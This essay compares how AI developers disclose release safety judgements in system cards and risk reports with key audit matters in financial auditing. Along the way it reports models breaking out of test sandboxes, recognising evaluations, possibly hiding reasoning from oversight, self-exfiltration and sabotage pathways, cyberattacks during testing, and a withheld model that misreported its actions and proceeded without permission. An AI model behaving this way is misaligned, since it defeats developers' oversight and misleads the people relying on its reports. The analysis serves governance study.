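# Disclosing the safety judgements behind frontier AI releases in model cards and audit reports

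## Release decisions, safety documents and the meaning of assurance

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of what current systems can do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes models up to a year behind the best. Before a company releases such a model, its staff test it for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, decide whether the results and the safeguards justify release, and publish a document about what they found. The tests only partly answer whether release is justified, so people have to decide, for instance, whether a low score on a weapons test means that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. A safety judgement is a conclusion like this, which the release depends on but the evidence does not settle.

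AI developers have no agreed format for reporting the safety judgements behind a release. In financial auditing, international standards require the auditor of a listed company to describe the "key audit matters", the points that mattered most in that year's audit. How far this format could work for AI depends on who makes each release decision, which documents are produced, and what an outside party promises by signing one.

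### How a release decision runs

In September 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. The general public got Claude Fable 5.1, which has filters that block risky requests in biology and cybersecurity, while vetted users got Claude Mythos 5.1, which has looser filters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two forms lets a reader follow most of the decision.

The process begins with testing, most of which Anthropic did itself. It ran some tests on versions of the model without safeguards, because it is hard to tell what a model can do when it refuses to answer. Outside evaluators tested additional versions, and Anthropic took their findings into account in its conclusions about risk.

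Staff then compare the results with the developer's safety framework, which sets out which capabilities trigger which safeguards and who decides on release. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) mostly describes its thresholds in words. One covers models that could stand in for the rare experts whom even a well-funded team now needs to develop a new biological or chemical weapon. No test score corresponds to that description, and Anthropic concedes in the policy that it cannot specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

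The threshold for automating AI research looks more exact, but one of the two ways to reach it depends partly on plausibility, which no instrument measures. The first is for a model to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is for AI progress to run at double the fastest sustained pace seen before AI contributed much to the work, with automation a "plausible" explanation for a substantial part of the doubling.

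A threshold determination is a decision about whether a model has reached such a level. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known weapon, that it could not replace the rare experts, and that this judgement carried "some uncertainty". Another result in the same card shows that a score may not settle a determination. In a test with simulated influence campaigns, a version of the model without safeguards scored inside the range that Anthropic had associated with its threshold for harmful manipulation. The company classed the result as inconclusive, because models had come to score near the top of the test and because its targets were simulated people. Both may be good reasons, but the company still had to judge whether they were sufficient.

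A release decision also involves choosing safeguards. Fable 5.1 was better at hacking than its predecessors, so Anthropic set its cybersecurity filters with a wider margin and accepted that they would block some harmless work. For biology, it kept the previous Fable model's safeguards. Testing cannot determine how much usefulness is worth losing for a given margin.

At Anthropic, a designated member of staff, the Responsible Scaling Officer, approves deployment decisions based on the risk assessments. For the company's periodic risk reports, this officer and the chief executive together make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and on any deployment plans that follow from it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with a say in who sits on the board. The board and the trust must approve a report only when the case for going ahead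 relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little to the danger that rival models already pose.

OpenAI divides the work differently. Under its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new version of the framework was on the way. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described one safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before it goes to outside users. The company added that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, which leaves open how often the group sees them.

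### The documents that come out of it

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document to accompany a trained model, stating what the model was for and how well it performed under different conditions and for different groups of people. The system card developed from it. Strictly, a system card covers the whole product, including its filters, and a model card covers only the model, but Brundage and colleagues observe that developers use the two terms almost interchangeably. The documents have also become much longer. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 runs to more than two hundred pages and includes weapons tests, coding benchmarks and interviews with the model about its own circumstances.

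A system card is published with a release and describes it. A risk report covers the combined catastrophic risk from a developer's models, including some that only its own staff can use. Anthropic has committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months and explaining in it whether the benefits justify the risks. The company previously tied its safeguards to a fixed set of ascending safety levels. It issued its first risk report under the third version of its policy, which dates from February 2026. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the new reports let the company signal that risk across the industry is unacceptably high even while it decides to proceed.

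Some developers also speak of safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Regulators of aviation and nuclear power have long worked with them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treated the full safety case as an aspiration and said that AI developers would struggle to match the rigour of those industries, partly because each new level of capability is unpredictable. By November, OpenAI was listing safety cases among the processes it had introduced.

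### Measurement, process fact and judgement

All these documents mix three kinds of statement, which one small example can separate. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) summarises a test of Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. Anthropic ran the model through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Most of the tasks could be solved only by breaking out. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, an earlier model.

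The 3.1% figure is a measurement. The test's designers made choices, such as how far to weaken the sandbox and what to count as breaking out, but anyone with the same model, scenarios and scoring rule should get roughly the same number. The UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR, a group that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, tested the model before release. This is a fact about process, and anyone can confirm it by asking those organisations. Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations is low is a safety judgement.

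Concluding "low" from 3.1% assumes, among other things, that the model behaves in the world roughly as it did in the sandbox. One reason to doubt this is that both forms of the new model voiced suspicion that they were being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model. Help Net Security reported that Anthropic says this makes real-world behaviour harder to predict. A model may stay inside the sandbox because it suspects a test, in which case part of the fall from 39% would reflect the model being better at recognising tests. Anthropic also drew on monitoring during training, internal transcripts, outside testing and studies of the model's inner workings, which can reduce this doubt in a way that rerunning the same 1,800 scenarios cannot.

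For a test of ability, the corresponding judgement is whether elicitation was thorough, meaning that the testers drew out everything the model can do and that better prompts, better tools or more attempts would not have raised the score by much. A low score supports a claim of safety only if elicitation was thorough, and the score alone does not show whether it was.

Readers can accept every number in a system card and still reject a conclusion. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the new model's card section by section and objected sharply to how Anthropic had handled one of its two threat models for autonomy. To weigh such an objection, a reader first has to find the disputed judgement, which is hard in a two-hundred-page document that mixes judgements with measurements.

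### Evaluation, verification, review and audit

Outsiders can examine a claim like the one about the sandbox in several ways, but the usual terms for these overlap. Brundage and colleagues define four terms. Evaluation is any activity that measures, characterises or analyses a model, a system or the organisation behind it. Verification is confirming whether a specific claim is true. Assessment is any activity that involves evaluation or verification. An audit is a systematic assessment in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to provide assurance that its information is accurate or that it meets the applicable standards.

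The 3.1% figure from the sandbox test is the result of an evaluation. Verification would mean that somebody else checked the logs or reran the scenarios and confirmed the figure. An audit would go much further and might examine whether the tested model was the one released, whether Anthropic had left out a test with less favourable results, and whether the people who signed off followed the company's own policy. Brundage and colleagues require deep and secure access to non-public information for a full frontier AI audit, and they grade the strength of the result using four AI Assurance Levels.

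This scheme does not define "review" separately. In practice it tends to mean that outside experts read a developer's argument, usually with some confidential material, and comment on whether the conclusion follows. The external review provided for in Anthropic's policy fits that description, because the reviewer comments on the strength of the reasoning and says where it disagrees. Reviews and audits can overlap. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels.

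### Who prepares and who audits

Financial reporting strictly separates writing a company's financial statements from auditing them. Management writes the statements, and many of the figures depend on judgement. For example, a firm that sells on credit has to estimate how many of its customers will never pay, and a higher estimate lowers that year's profit. Accounting standards require management to disclose the judgements and estimates that matter most to the figures. The auditor, an independent firm, gathers evidence, challenges the estimates and gives an opinion on whether the statements as a whole are fair. If the auditor thinks an important estimate is wrong and management refuses to change it, the auditor's main recourse is to say so in the opinion.

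An annual report can contain two explanations of the same judgement. For example, management explains how it arrived at the figure for unpaid bills, and the auditor explains, under "key audit matters", why that figure needed special attention in the audit.

An AI developer has the role that management has in an audit. It runs the tests, draws the conclusions and writes the model card. The auditor's role is mostly unfilled. At the start of 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that frontier AI auditing, as they define it, did not yet exist. The outside testers whom developers name in system cards have a different role from an auditor's. They supply evidence that the developer uses to reach its own conclusion, much as a surveyor values a building for the management of the company that owns it.

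A company can also audit itself, within limits. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a unit that reports directly to the board and examines risk management and controls across the company. Such a unit can see more than most outsiders, but it remains part of the company, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that keeping it independent would be hard in fast-moving, founder-led firms.

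### What assurance means

Assurance is a conclusion that an independent practitioner draws from evidence, against stated criteria, so that readers can have more confidence in someone else's claim. Gomez and colleagues take a related definition from the internal auditors' professional body, which defines assurance as evidence-backed statements that an organisation's governance, risk management and controls are effective.

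People most easily forget the criteria. An auditor can test whether a company followed its release procedure because the procedure is written down, but has little to test "the risk is low" against until somebody defines "low". The strength of assurance also depends on how much work supports the conclusion.

A respected body's name on a document conveys none of this, so readers fill in the rest themselves. Accountants have long called this problem the expectation gap. As Brundage and colleagues note, much of the public believes that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, while the auditor's actual mandate is more modest. They add that readers can also be misled when the checking was sound but covered less than they suppose. For example, an auditor may correctly find that a company's flagship product is well controlled but never look at a riskier model that only the staff use, and readers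 may mistake that finding for a verdict on the whole company. Findings also go out of date, sometimes within weeks, as developers change the models and the software around them.

Readers of AI release announcements and coverage can easily mistake outside testing for outside endorsement. In its report on Mythos 5.2, Help Net Security states in one sentence that Anthropic assessed the risk as low and in the next that the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR tested the model. Both sentences are accurate, but a hurried reader will conclude that the three outside bodies agreed the risk was low, which neither sentence supports. The September card for Mythos 5.1 comes closer to an endorsement. In it, Anthropic wrote that METR's testing had produced findings "consistent with" its own assessment of the risk from automated research. But findings can be consistent with a conclusion without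 establishing it, and the phrase is Anthropic's. *Frontier AI Auditing* itself has more than forty authors and cautions on its first page that, except for the corresponding author, being listed does not mean endorsing everything in it.

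## How developers now report the judgements behind a release

Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes the company's models as of 15 July. It covers three sources of catastrophe: misaligned models causing harm on their own, AI speeding up AI research faster than anyone can manage, and chemical and biological weapons. The most capable model in the report, which Anthropic calls only Model 2, is available only inside the company. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had no plan to release it. Staff use Model 2 heavily, so the judgements that mattered were about whether they could safely keep using it.

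### Eight claims with grades

The misalignment section defines a model's computation as misaligned if a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Anthropic's published constitution for its models, and if it could plausibly affect what the model does. This narrow definition excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code. Anthropic then lists eight pathways to catastrophe, including a model sabotaging safety research, copying itself out of the company's control, or planting flaws in code for later models to exploit.

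The company splits the risk from these pathways into three parts. One is misalignment it already knows about. Another is unknown misalignment that is pervasive, meaning that it would show up across a broad range of inputs. The last is unknown misalignment that depends on context and appears only under conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. For each part, the risk is a product:

risk = probability that the misalignment occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that nobody prevents

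The total is the sum of the three products. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz went through the argument claim by claim. He accepted this formula as an accounting identity but doubted that anyone can measure the quantities in it, which Anthropic describes in words.

| Claim | Anthropic's conclusion | Page |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities | 27 |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment is "low" | 36 |
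| 3 | Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" | 39 |
| 4 | Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is "low" | 51 |
| 5 | Safeguards are "likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from known and context-dependent misalignment | 53 |
| 6 | Safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | 63 |
| 7 | The list of threats is "sufficient" | 63 |
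| 8 | Risk from misalignment that somebody engineers on purpose is "low" | 65 |

The layout makes these judgements easier to find than they were six months earlier. In the contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026, the headings for the claims only name topics, such as "Prior expectations" and "Alignment assessment". In the August list, the headings are full sentences that include the grade, so a reader can follow the outline of the argument without opening the chapters.

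It is harder to see how the grades combine. Four lines of argument support Claim 3. Anthropic judges hidden pervasive misalignment "unlikely" from experience with earlier models, "somewhat unlikely" from experiments with training designed to produce misaligned models, "somewhat unlikely" from a study of how it trained the current models, and "unlikely" from tests of the finished models. It concludes that such misalignment is "very unlikely", which is sound if the four lines are largely independent. As a hypothetical example, if each line cut the odds to a third, four independent lines would cut them to one eighty-first, but four lines that all fail in the same circumstances would cut them far less.

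Claim 1 concerns covert capabilities, which are a model's abilities to evade oversight on purpose, for instance by planning without leaving signs of it in its written reasoning. If models had strong covert capabilities, a clean record in training and testing would mean little. Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would then fail, but it does so under "Looking forward" on page 74, nearly fifty pages after Claim 1 begins. Claim 1 grades strong covert capabilities only as "unlikely". If that word allows for a one-in-ten chance, much of the remaining argument has the same chance of having lost its support. The chance of catastrophe would still be much smaller, because a model that could hide misbehaviour might not be misaligned, but a reader cannot work out how much smaller from grades given only in words.

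The two-page limitations section has four headings. Models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes. Their abilities and inclinations might change suddenly with scale. They might recognise tests more often than the company thinks, and some context-dependent misalignment might be more harmful and harder to find than it expects. Kumari reported in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic also conceded that its ways of measuring how often models recognise tests are imperfect, and that models may understand how it monitors them better than its researchers think.

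Some of these possibilities would falsify numbered claims. Stronger covert capabilities would contradict Claim 1, and more harmful hidden misalignment would contradict Claim 4. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic concedes versions of his objections at several points but leaves its conclusions unchanged. A developer need not drop a premise just because it might be false, but "might" could mean one chance in five or one in five hundred, and those would justify different ratings.

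He disputes Claim 7 for a different reason. Anthropic listed eight pathways and then explained why each is under control. He thinks this is weak evidence about threats outside the list, because the company had thought about how to handle those eight in particular. It would be more informative to see how the safeguards fared against dangers their designers did not have in mind.

### From "very low" to "low"

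Anthropic gives its overall rating for misalignment on page 71. The rating rose from "very low" in February to "low" in August. Anthropic says it chose the higher rating because it had become less certain, and that the arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low", so the numbered claims did not produce the change.

The uncertainty came from incidents in cybersecurity tests. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that three of the company's models had carried out cyberattacks during internal testing. According to Mowshowitz, models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs, and Anthropic discovered this only in a large retrospective review, which it began after a similar incident at OpenAI. He takes this as evidence against Anthropic's confidence that it would notice a model misbehaving. This is a fair objection to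 Claim 5, which depends partly on Anthropic detecting at least one of a model's attempts. The incidents were surely evidence at least of how well Anthropic knew its own systems, although The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* attributes the higher rating to uncertainty rather than new evidence.

Anthropic's judgement of the argument as a whole therefore decided the published rating. The company thought the argument might contain a mistake that none of the eight claims identifies. No list of claims can fully capture this kind of doubt, and a reader who checked only the claims would reach the wrong rating.

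Mowshowitz also questioned the suggestion that "very low" remained defensible. Claim 8 rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", and the overall risk cannot be lower than the risk from one of its parts. Anthropic could answer that "very low" applied only to unintended misalignment, but then the overall rating should have been "low" from the start, with no need for extra caution to justify it. Mowshowitz himself leans towards "medium", but he adds that nobody has strictly defined the difference between these words. Without such definitions, more evidence could not settle the disagreement.

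Under Anthropic's policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive decide whether such an assessment is adequate. An unusual part of the document shows that their decision was close. Anthropic gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. The Next Web reported that the review took 24 minutes. According to the resulting text, the decision to raise the rating was "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides.

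The same text contains criticisms, which Anthropic published and called fair. One passage was more reassuring than the internal record warranted, because a mechanism for keeping certain material out of training had failed repeatedly and some evaluations had leaked into the training data. Anthropic had also removed an incident that, in the review's assessment, was among the most informative about alignment. The company said the first issue would have been worth covering in more detail if there had been more time. A review by the company's own model is no substitute for an outside one, but this one revealed that senior staff disagreed and that an important incident was missing, neither of which readers could have guessed.

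Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has the power to request an external review of the report but had not done so before publication. In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the document.

### Eleven months with the filters off

Most press coverage led with the misalignment rating. The Next Web argued that the most serious disclosure was in the fourth section, on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic uses classifiers, separate models that screen conversations, to block help with biological weapons. It first released models with these safeguards in May 2025, but until April 2026 the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models.

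Around 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors had no screening that could stop even the less sophisticated kind of attacker Anthropic plans for. A software setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody could find suspicious conversations later without going back to the raw transcripts. Anthropic concedes in a footnote that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job at one of the vendors.

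Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything human users wrote in the period to find out whether anybody had abused the gap. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Staff read those 62, plus 30 red-teaming transcripts picked at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

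The figures make the conclusion plausible but do not prove it. Reading flagged transcripts can reveal false alarms, but not dangerous conversations that the screening model missed. The number it may have missed depends on how well it detects a careful user who spreads a question over several innocent-looking requests. "Very unlikely" is therefore a safety judgement in the sense used here, and the published counts let readers see the evidence for it.

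The discovery had a larger effect on Anthropic's confidence in what it knew. The company wrote that it now thought other undiscovered problems of this kind were more likely. It also revisited its February assessment, which had not considered the contractor platforms, and changed the rating for that period from "very low" to "low". A reader in February could have checked every step in the published argument and still missed the error, because the decisive judgement was which systems to examine, and Anthropic had not identified that as a judgement.

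In a second failure on the same platforms, a few contractors used a flaw to obtain a key that gave them access to models outside their assigned work. The flaw exposed one of these models, the powerful Mythos Preview, for about two weeks with no blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip, contained it within 90 minutes, and reported that nobody had taken model weights or customer data.

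### Where the threshold sits

A developer can also change whether a model meets a threshold by redefining the threshold. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, but now requires a model that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The Next Web reports that Anthropic assessed that its models may significantly help relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, the same assessment could have meant that the models met the threshold.

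Anthropic discloses the change on page 14 of the report, in a list of policy revisions, but the conclusion that depends on it comes much later, in the section on weapons. Mowshowitz considers the substitution of experts a reasonable main scenario but worries about ignoring other routes to a weapon. He accepts that developers must sometimes relax their rules, because rules that could never be relaxed would have to be lax from the start. But he wants the bar for relaxing them to be much higher, especially when a model is about to cross the threshold.

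Anthropic judged that its models had not reached the threshold for automated research, but said it was less confident of this than before. One piece of evidence was CoBench, which tests whether a model can find the root cause of technical problems that the company's staff had already solved. Model 2 succeeded on 62.8% and Mythos 5 on 50.3%. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. That line is a judgement, and a company that set it at 60% would have read Model 2's score as a warning. Anthropic also estimated that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Its clearest tests could no longer help with this, because models had reached the top of the scale.

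Even a professional reader can misunderstand these judgements. On the day of publication, SiliconANGLE reported that the document had two categories of risk, one for catastrophes such as biological weapons and another for "smaller hazards", which it said included models tampering with an organisation's systems. Anthropic in fact treats such tampering as its first catastrophic threat and automated research as another, and it covers weapons separately. The article gave the correct ratings, "very low" and then "low", but applied them to a risk it had wrongly described as minor. One hurried news story is weak evidence about readers in general, but it got the document's basic structure wrong even though the contents list sets it out.

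### OpenAI's judgements on the Astra models

OpenAI put its main determination about GPT-6 Astra at the start of its release documents. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, begins with a numbered list of the most important things to know about the launch. The first item is that the model meets the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI explains that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra (2026), which Free Systems' *Model Cards* site lists at 28,000 words, opens with the same overview, so readers can learn of the determination from the first page.

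The company had published a weaker conclusion four weeks earlier. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, reports that the company had concluded the previous night that it "cannot rule out" Critical capabilities, based on test results from the preceding few days and experts' assessments. This shows that people's opinions contributed to the determination alongside the scores. The conclusion also differs from the one in September. A company may be unable to rule out a capability because it has too little evidence, but it needs evidence that the capability is present to say that a model meets a threshold.

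Meeting the threshold did not by itself decide the release. Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI may release a model above a High or Critical threshold only once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks, and for a Critical model the same standard applies during development. The release therefore depended on the judgement that the safeguards were sufficient. In the first item of its overview, OpenAI also reports that it had significantly strengthened its protections, but stronger protections are not necessarily sufficient. A reader who stops at the threshold sees the most alarming determination but misses the one that permitted the launch. Part of the case for sufficiency was a limit on access. OpenAI had said before the release that only a group of testers would at first get the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

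The card also has a dated log of changes. On 22 September OpenAI noted that it had updated some of the alignment evaluations and put the new results in an appendix. A week later it added another appendix on Dots, always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra. Readers can see from the log that the evidence and the uses of the model changed after the release, but not whether the original judgement about safeguards still holds for an agent that runs all the time.

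Decisions not to release a model can be harder to trace, because developers normally publish system cards only for models they release. At the end of September OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, explained why in an interview with The Wall Street Journal, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. She said the model was less consistently honest with users than its predecessor about what it had done, and more prone to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI's November account of how it manages risk mentions the model in passing, as an example of holding back a release that needs more time to meet the company's standards.

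OpenAI's September guidelines on safety cases do not apply to releases. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* noted OpenAI's caveat that they cover only reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, and exclude use by staff or the public. In Mowshowitz's summary, the guidelines provide for approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and for dissents, in which staff set out in advance how a plan could go wrong. They also call for a full account of the remaining risk. A reader of a report on a release decision would likewise want to know who approved it, who objected and what danger was left.

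In November, OpenAI specified the deciding judgement for the later stages, writing that at each stage it evaluates whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. It was vaguer about who makes this judgement than the 2025 framework, which left approval to the company's leadership, and a reader cannot tell which person or group made it for a given model.

### Google and the counts of disclosure

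Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, apparently in breach of promises it had made to governments. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the company had committed to disclosing its models' capabilities and limitations and to being transparent about its risk assessments and their outcomes. A Google DeepMind spokesperson answered that the model had undergone testing before release. The public learned from this that Google had looked for dangers, but not what it had concluded or why the results justified a launch, and readers had no document to consult for that judgement until a card appeared.

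Free Systems has collected 28 cards for models from nine developers, and it invites readers to compare them and look for gaps in the reporting. Nine cards are for OpenAI models, seven are for Anthropic models, and only two are for Google models. The Google models are Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, from September 2026. The site chose which models to include, so these counts do not rank the companies by openness.

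The *Google Transparency Report*, part of a December 2025 index from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, uses a stricter method. Assessors check the company's disclosures against a fixed question for each item, then award or withhold a point and give a written reason. Google earned a point, for example, for naming its web crawler and explaining how websites can opt out of it. Others can repeat and dispute the scoring because each question has a fairly definite answer.

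This scoring method suits facts better than safety judgements. An assessor can easily check whether a company names its crawler. But a company can earn the point for a safety judgement by stating in one sentence that its safeguards are sufficient, without saying who decided this, what evidence pointed the other way or how close the decision was. Anthropic's August report would score well on almost any list of items, and its predecessor might have done so in February, even though it left out the contractor platforms. To count judgements, an assessor would first have to work out which conclusions the release depended on, including any that the developer never wrote down.

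## How key audit matters work in financial reporting

For decades, investors learned from an auditor's report only whether a company's accounts had passed. The auditor either gave a clean opinion, meaning that the statements were fair in all material respects, or explained why they fell short. Most listed companies passed, and auditors used standard wording, so the reports were much alike and investors could not tell which figures had been hard to audit.

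In a filing published as the SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2017), the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for audits of companies listed in the United States, said that the auditor's report had barely changed since the 1940s, while businesses had become more complex and their accounts relied more on estimates. Auditors made difficult judgements about those estimates but told shareholders nothing about them. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose standards apply in much of the rest of the world, heard similar complaints. According to its *Basis for Conclusions* (2015), readers valued the auditor's opinion but wanted to learn more from the audit.

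Regulators kept the pass-or-fail opinion and made auditors add a description of the hardest parts of the audit. Many companies objected. They expected the descriptions to repeat their own notes to the accounts and become boilerplate, and they worried that auditors would reveal unpublished company information. These objections explain many of the limits in the final rules.

### The British reform of 2013

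Britain acted first, with the Financial Reporting Council's *International Standard on Auditing (UK and Ireland) 700* (2013). The standard required auditors to describe the risks of material misstatement that had most affected the audit's strategy, its use of resources and the team's efforts. A misstatement is material if it is large or important enough to affect readers' decisions. The requirement applied to audits of companies that report on how they follow the UK Corporate Governance Code, chiefly those with a premium stock-market listing.

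Auditors also had to publish the materiality threshold they had used and explain how the scope of their work addressed the risks. If the threshold was £50 million, a reader knows that a £20 million error could remain in accounts that passed the audit. Britain still requires auditors to publish this figure, but the later international standard does not. Anthropic's risk ratings have no equivalent figure.

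The British rules also required the audit committee, the part of the board that oversees the accounts and the audit, to describe its work in the annual report. If the committee left out something that the auditor had raised and thought it should have disclosed, the auditor had to publish it instead.

### How auditors select the matters

The IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 701* (ISA 701) took effect for audits of listed companies covering periods ending on or after 15 December 2016. It defines key audit matters as those that, in the auditor's professional judgement, were "of most significance" in the current year's audit. The auditor selects them from a longer list.

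Auditors choose key audit matters from what they have communicated to "those charged with governance", usually the board or its audit committee, so the board should already know about every one. Other standards require auditors to tell this group about significant risks, serious difficulties during the audit, and the auditors' own views on the company's accounting policies and estimates.

From this list the auditor picks out the matters that required significant attention during the audit. The IAASB requires the auditor to consider:

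- areas with a higher risk of material misstatement;
- the auditor's own significant judgements about areas where management also had to use significant judgement, including highly uncertain estimates;
- the effect on the audit of significant events or transactions during the year.

None of these makes a matter qualify automatically. For example, auditing standards presume a risk of fraud in how every company records its revenue, but if a company's sales are simple, the auditor may give that risk little attention and not treat it as a key audit matter. A matter can also qualify without appearing in the accounts, as when a company replaces the computer system that records its sales and the auditor has to redesign the audit around it.

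The auditor then decides which of the remaining matters were the most significant. The auditor compares matters only within the same audit, so the most significant matter at one company might not be a key audit matter at another. Signs of significance include long and intense discussion with the board, a large amount of money at stake, the need for specialists or for advice from outside the audit team, and difficulty getting reliable evidence. The IAASB sets no maximum number of key audit matters but warns that a long list may contradict the idea of "most significance". It expects that the auditor of a listed company will rarely find none.

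The IAASB considered naming some matters that every auditor would have to report. Most commenters thought this would produce boilerplate. Four members of the Monitoring Group, which consists of international regulators and public bodies, still wanted a more prescriptive standard, so that auditors facing similar facts would choose similar matters and regulators could enforce the rule. Their concern was reasonable, because accounting firms that tried out the draft on past audits reported that they had chosen matters largely by intuition.

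The compromise left the choice to the auditor but required a record of it. For every matter that required significant attention, the auditor must document why it did or did not become a key audit matter. Auditors need not document why they decided that other matters did not require such attention. An inspector can therefore follow the final choice closely but may find no explanation for matters excluded earlier, where a serious misjudgement about importance would be hardest to detect.

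### What each entry contains

The auditor's report describes key audit matters in a separate section, each under its own subheading. For each matter, the auditor must explain why it was among the most significant and how the audit addressed it, and refer to any related disclosure by the company. This reference lets readers compare management's account of an estimate with the auditor's account of checking it.

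The IAASB lets auditors explain how they addressed a matter by describing their approach, summarising their procedures, indicating the outcome, adding key observations, or combining these. An auditor can therefore comply by listing procedures without disclosing the results. The IAASB's draft required even less. Auditors had to explain why the matter was significant, but had to describe its effect on the audit only where the explanation needed it.

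Investors wanted auditors to report their findings. A working group of the PCAOB's investor advisers said these would be the most valuable item for investors. Some investors suggested, for example, that auditors report whether management's estimates were balanced, mildly optimistic or mildly pessimistic. According to the SEC notice, the PCAOB agreed that such findings could be valuable and encouraged auditors to include them, but did not require it. The worry in both rule-making processes was that readers would take a finding about one estimate as a separate opinion on it.

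In Britain, the FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 701 (Revised May 2026)* (2026) now goes further by requiring auditors to describe the significant judgements their team made about each matter and, where relevant, to give their key observations. Accounting rules often allow a range of reasonable estimates, and the auditor may report whether management's figure lies near the middle of that range or near one end. This is much more informative than a list of procedures, because an investor who knows that an acceptable figure is at the optimistic end can allow for it.

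The FRC recognises that this will not always work. Some questions, such as whether an accounting treatment is appropriate, have only two answers, so there is no range to place the answer in. Auditors also do not have to do extra work just to have something to observe. The new rules apply to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2026, so companies with calendar-year accounts will generally publish their first reports under them in 2028.

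All these rules push auditors towards specific wording. If the auditors of ten banks all list bad loans, each should explain what made the estimate difficult at that bank in that year. Auditors have not always done this. When the FRC (2026) announced the revised standards in June, it complained that auditors' reports had grown longer and were often full of boilerplate that added little for readers.

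### The American test

American auditors report critical audit matters, or CAMs, under the PCAOB's *AS 3101*. A CAM is a matter that the auditor communicated, or was required to communicate, to the audit committee. It must also relate to accounts or disclosures that are material to the financial statements and have involved "especially challenging, subjective, or complex auditor judgment".

The last condition is about difficulty, whereas the international definition is about significance. A large but straightforward acquisition might take up much of an audit team's year and be a key audit matter but not a CAM, because the auditor did not have to make an especially hard judgement. The two tests will often identify the same matters, since the PCAOB tells auditors to consider similar factors, including the risk of misstatement, the uncertainty of management's estimates, unusual transactions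 and the need for specialist knowledge. The PCAOB also expects most audits to have at least one CAM.

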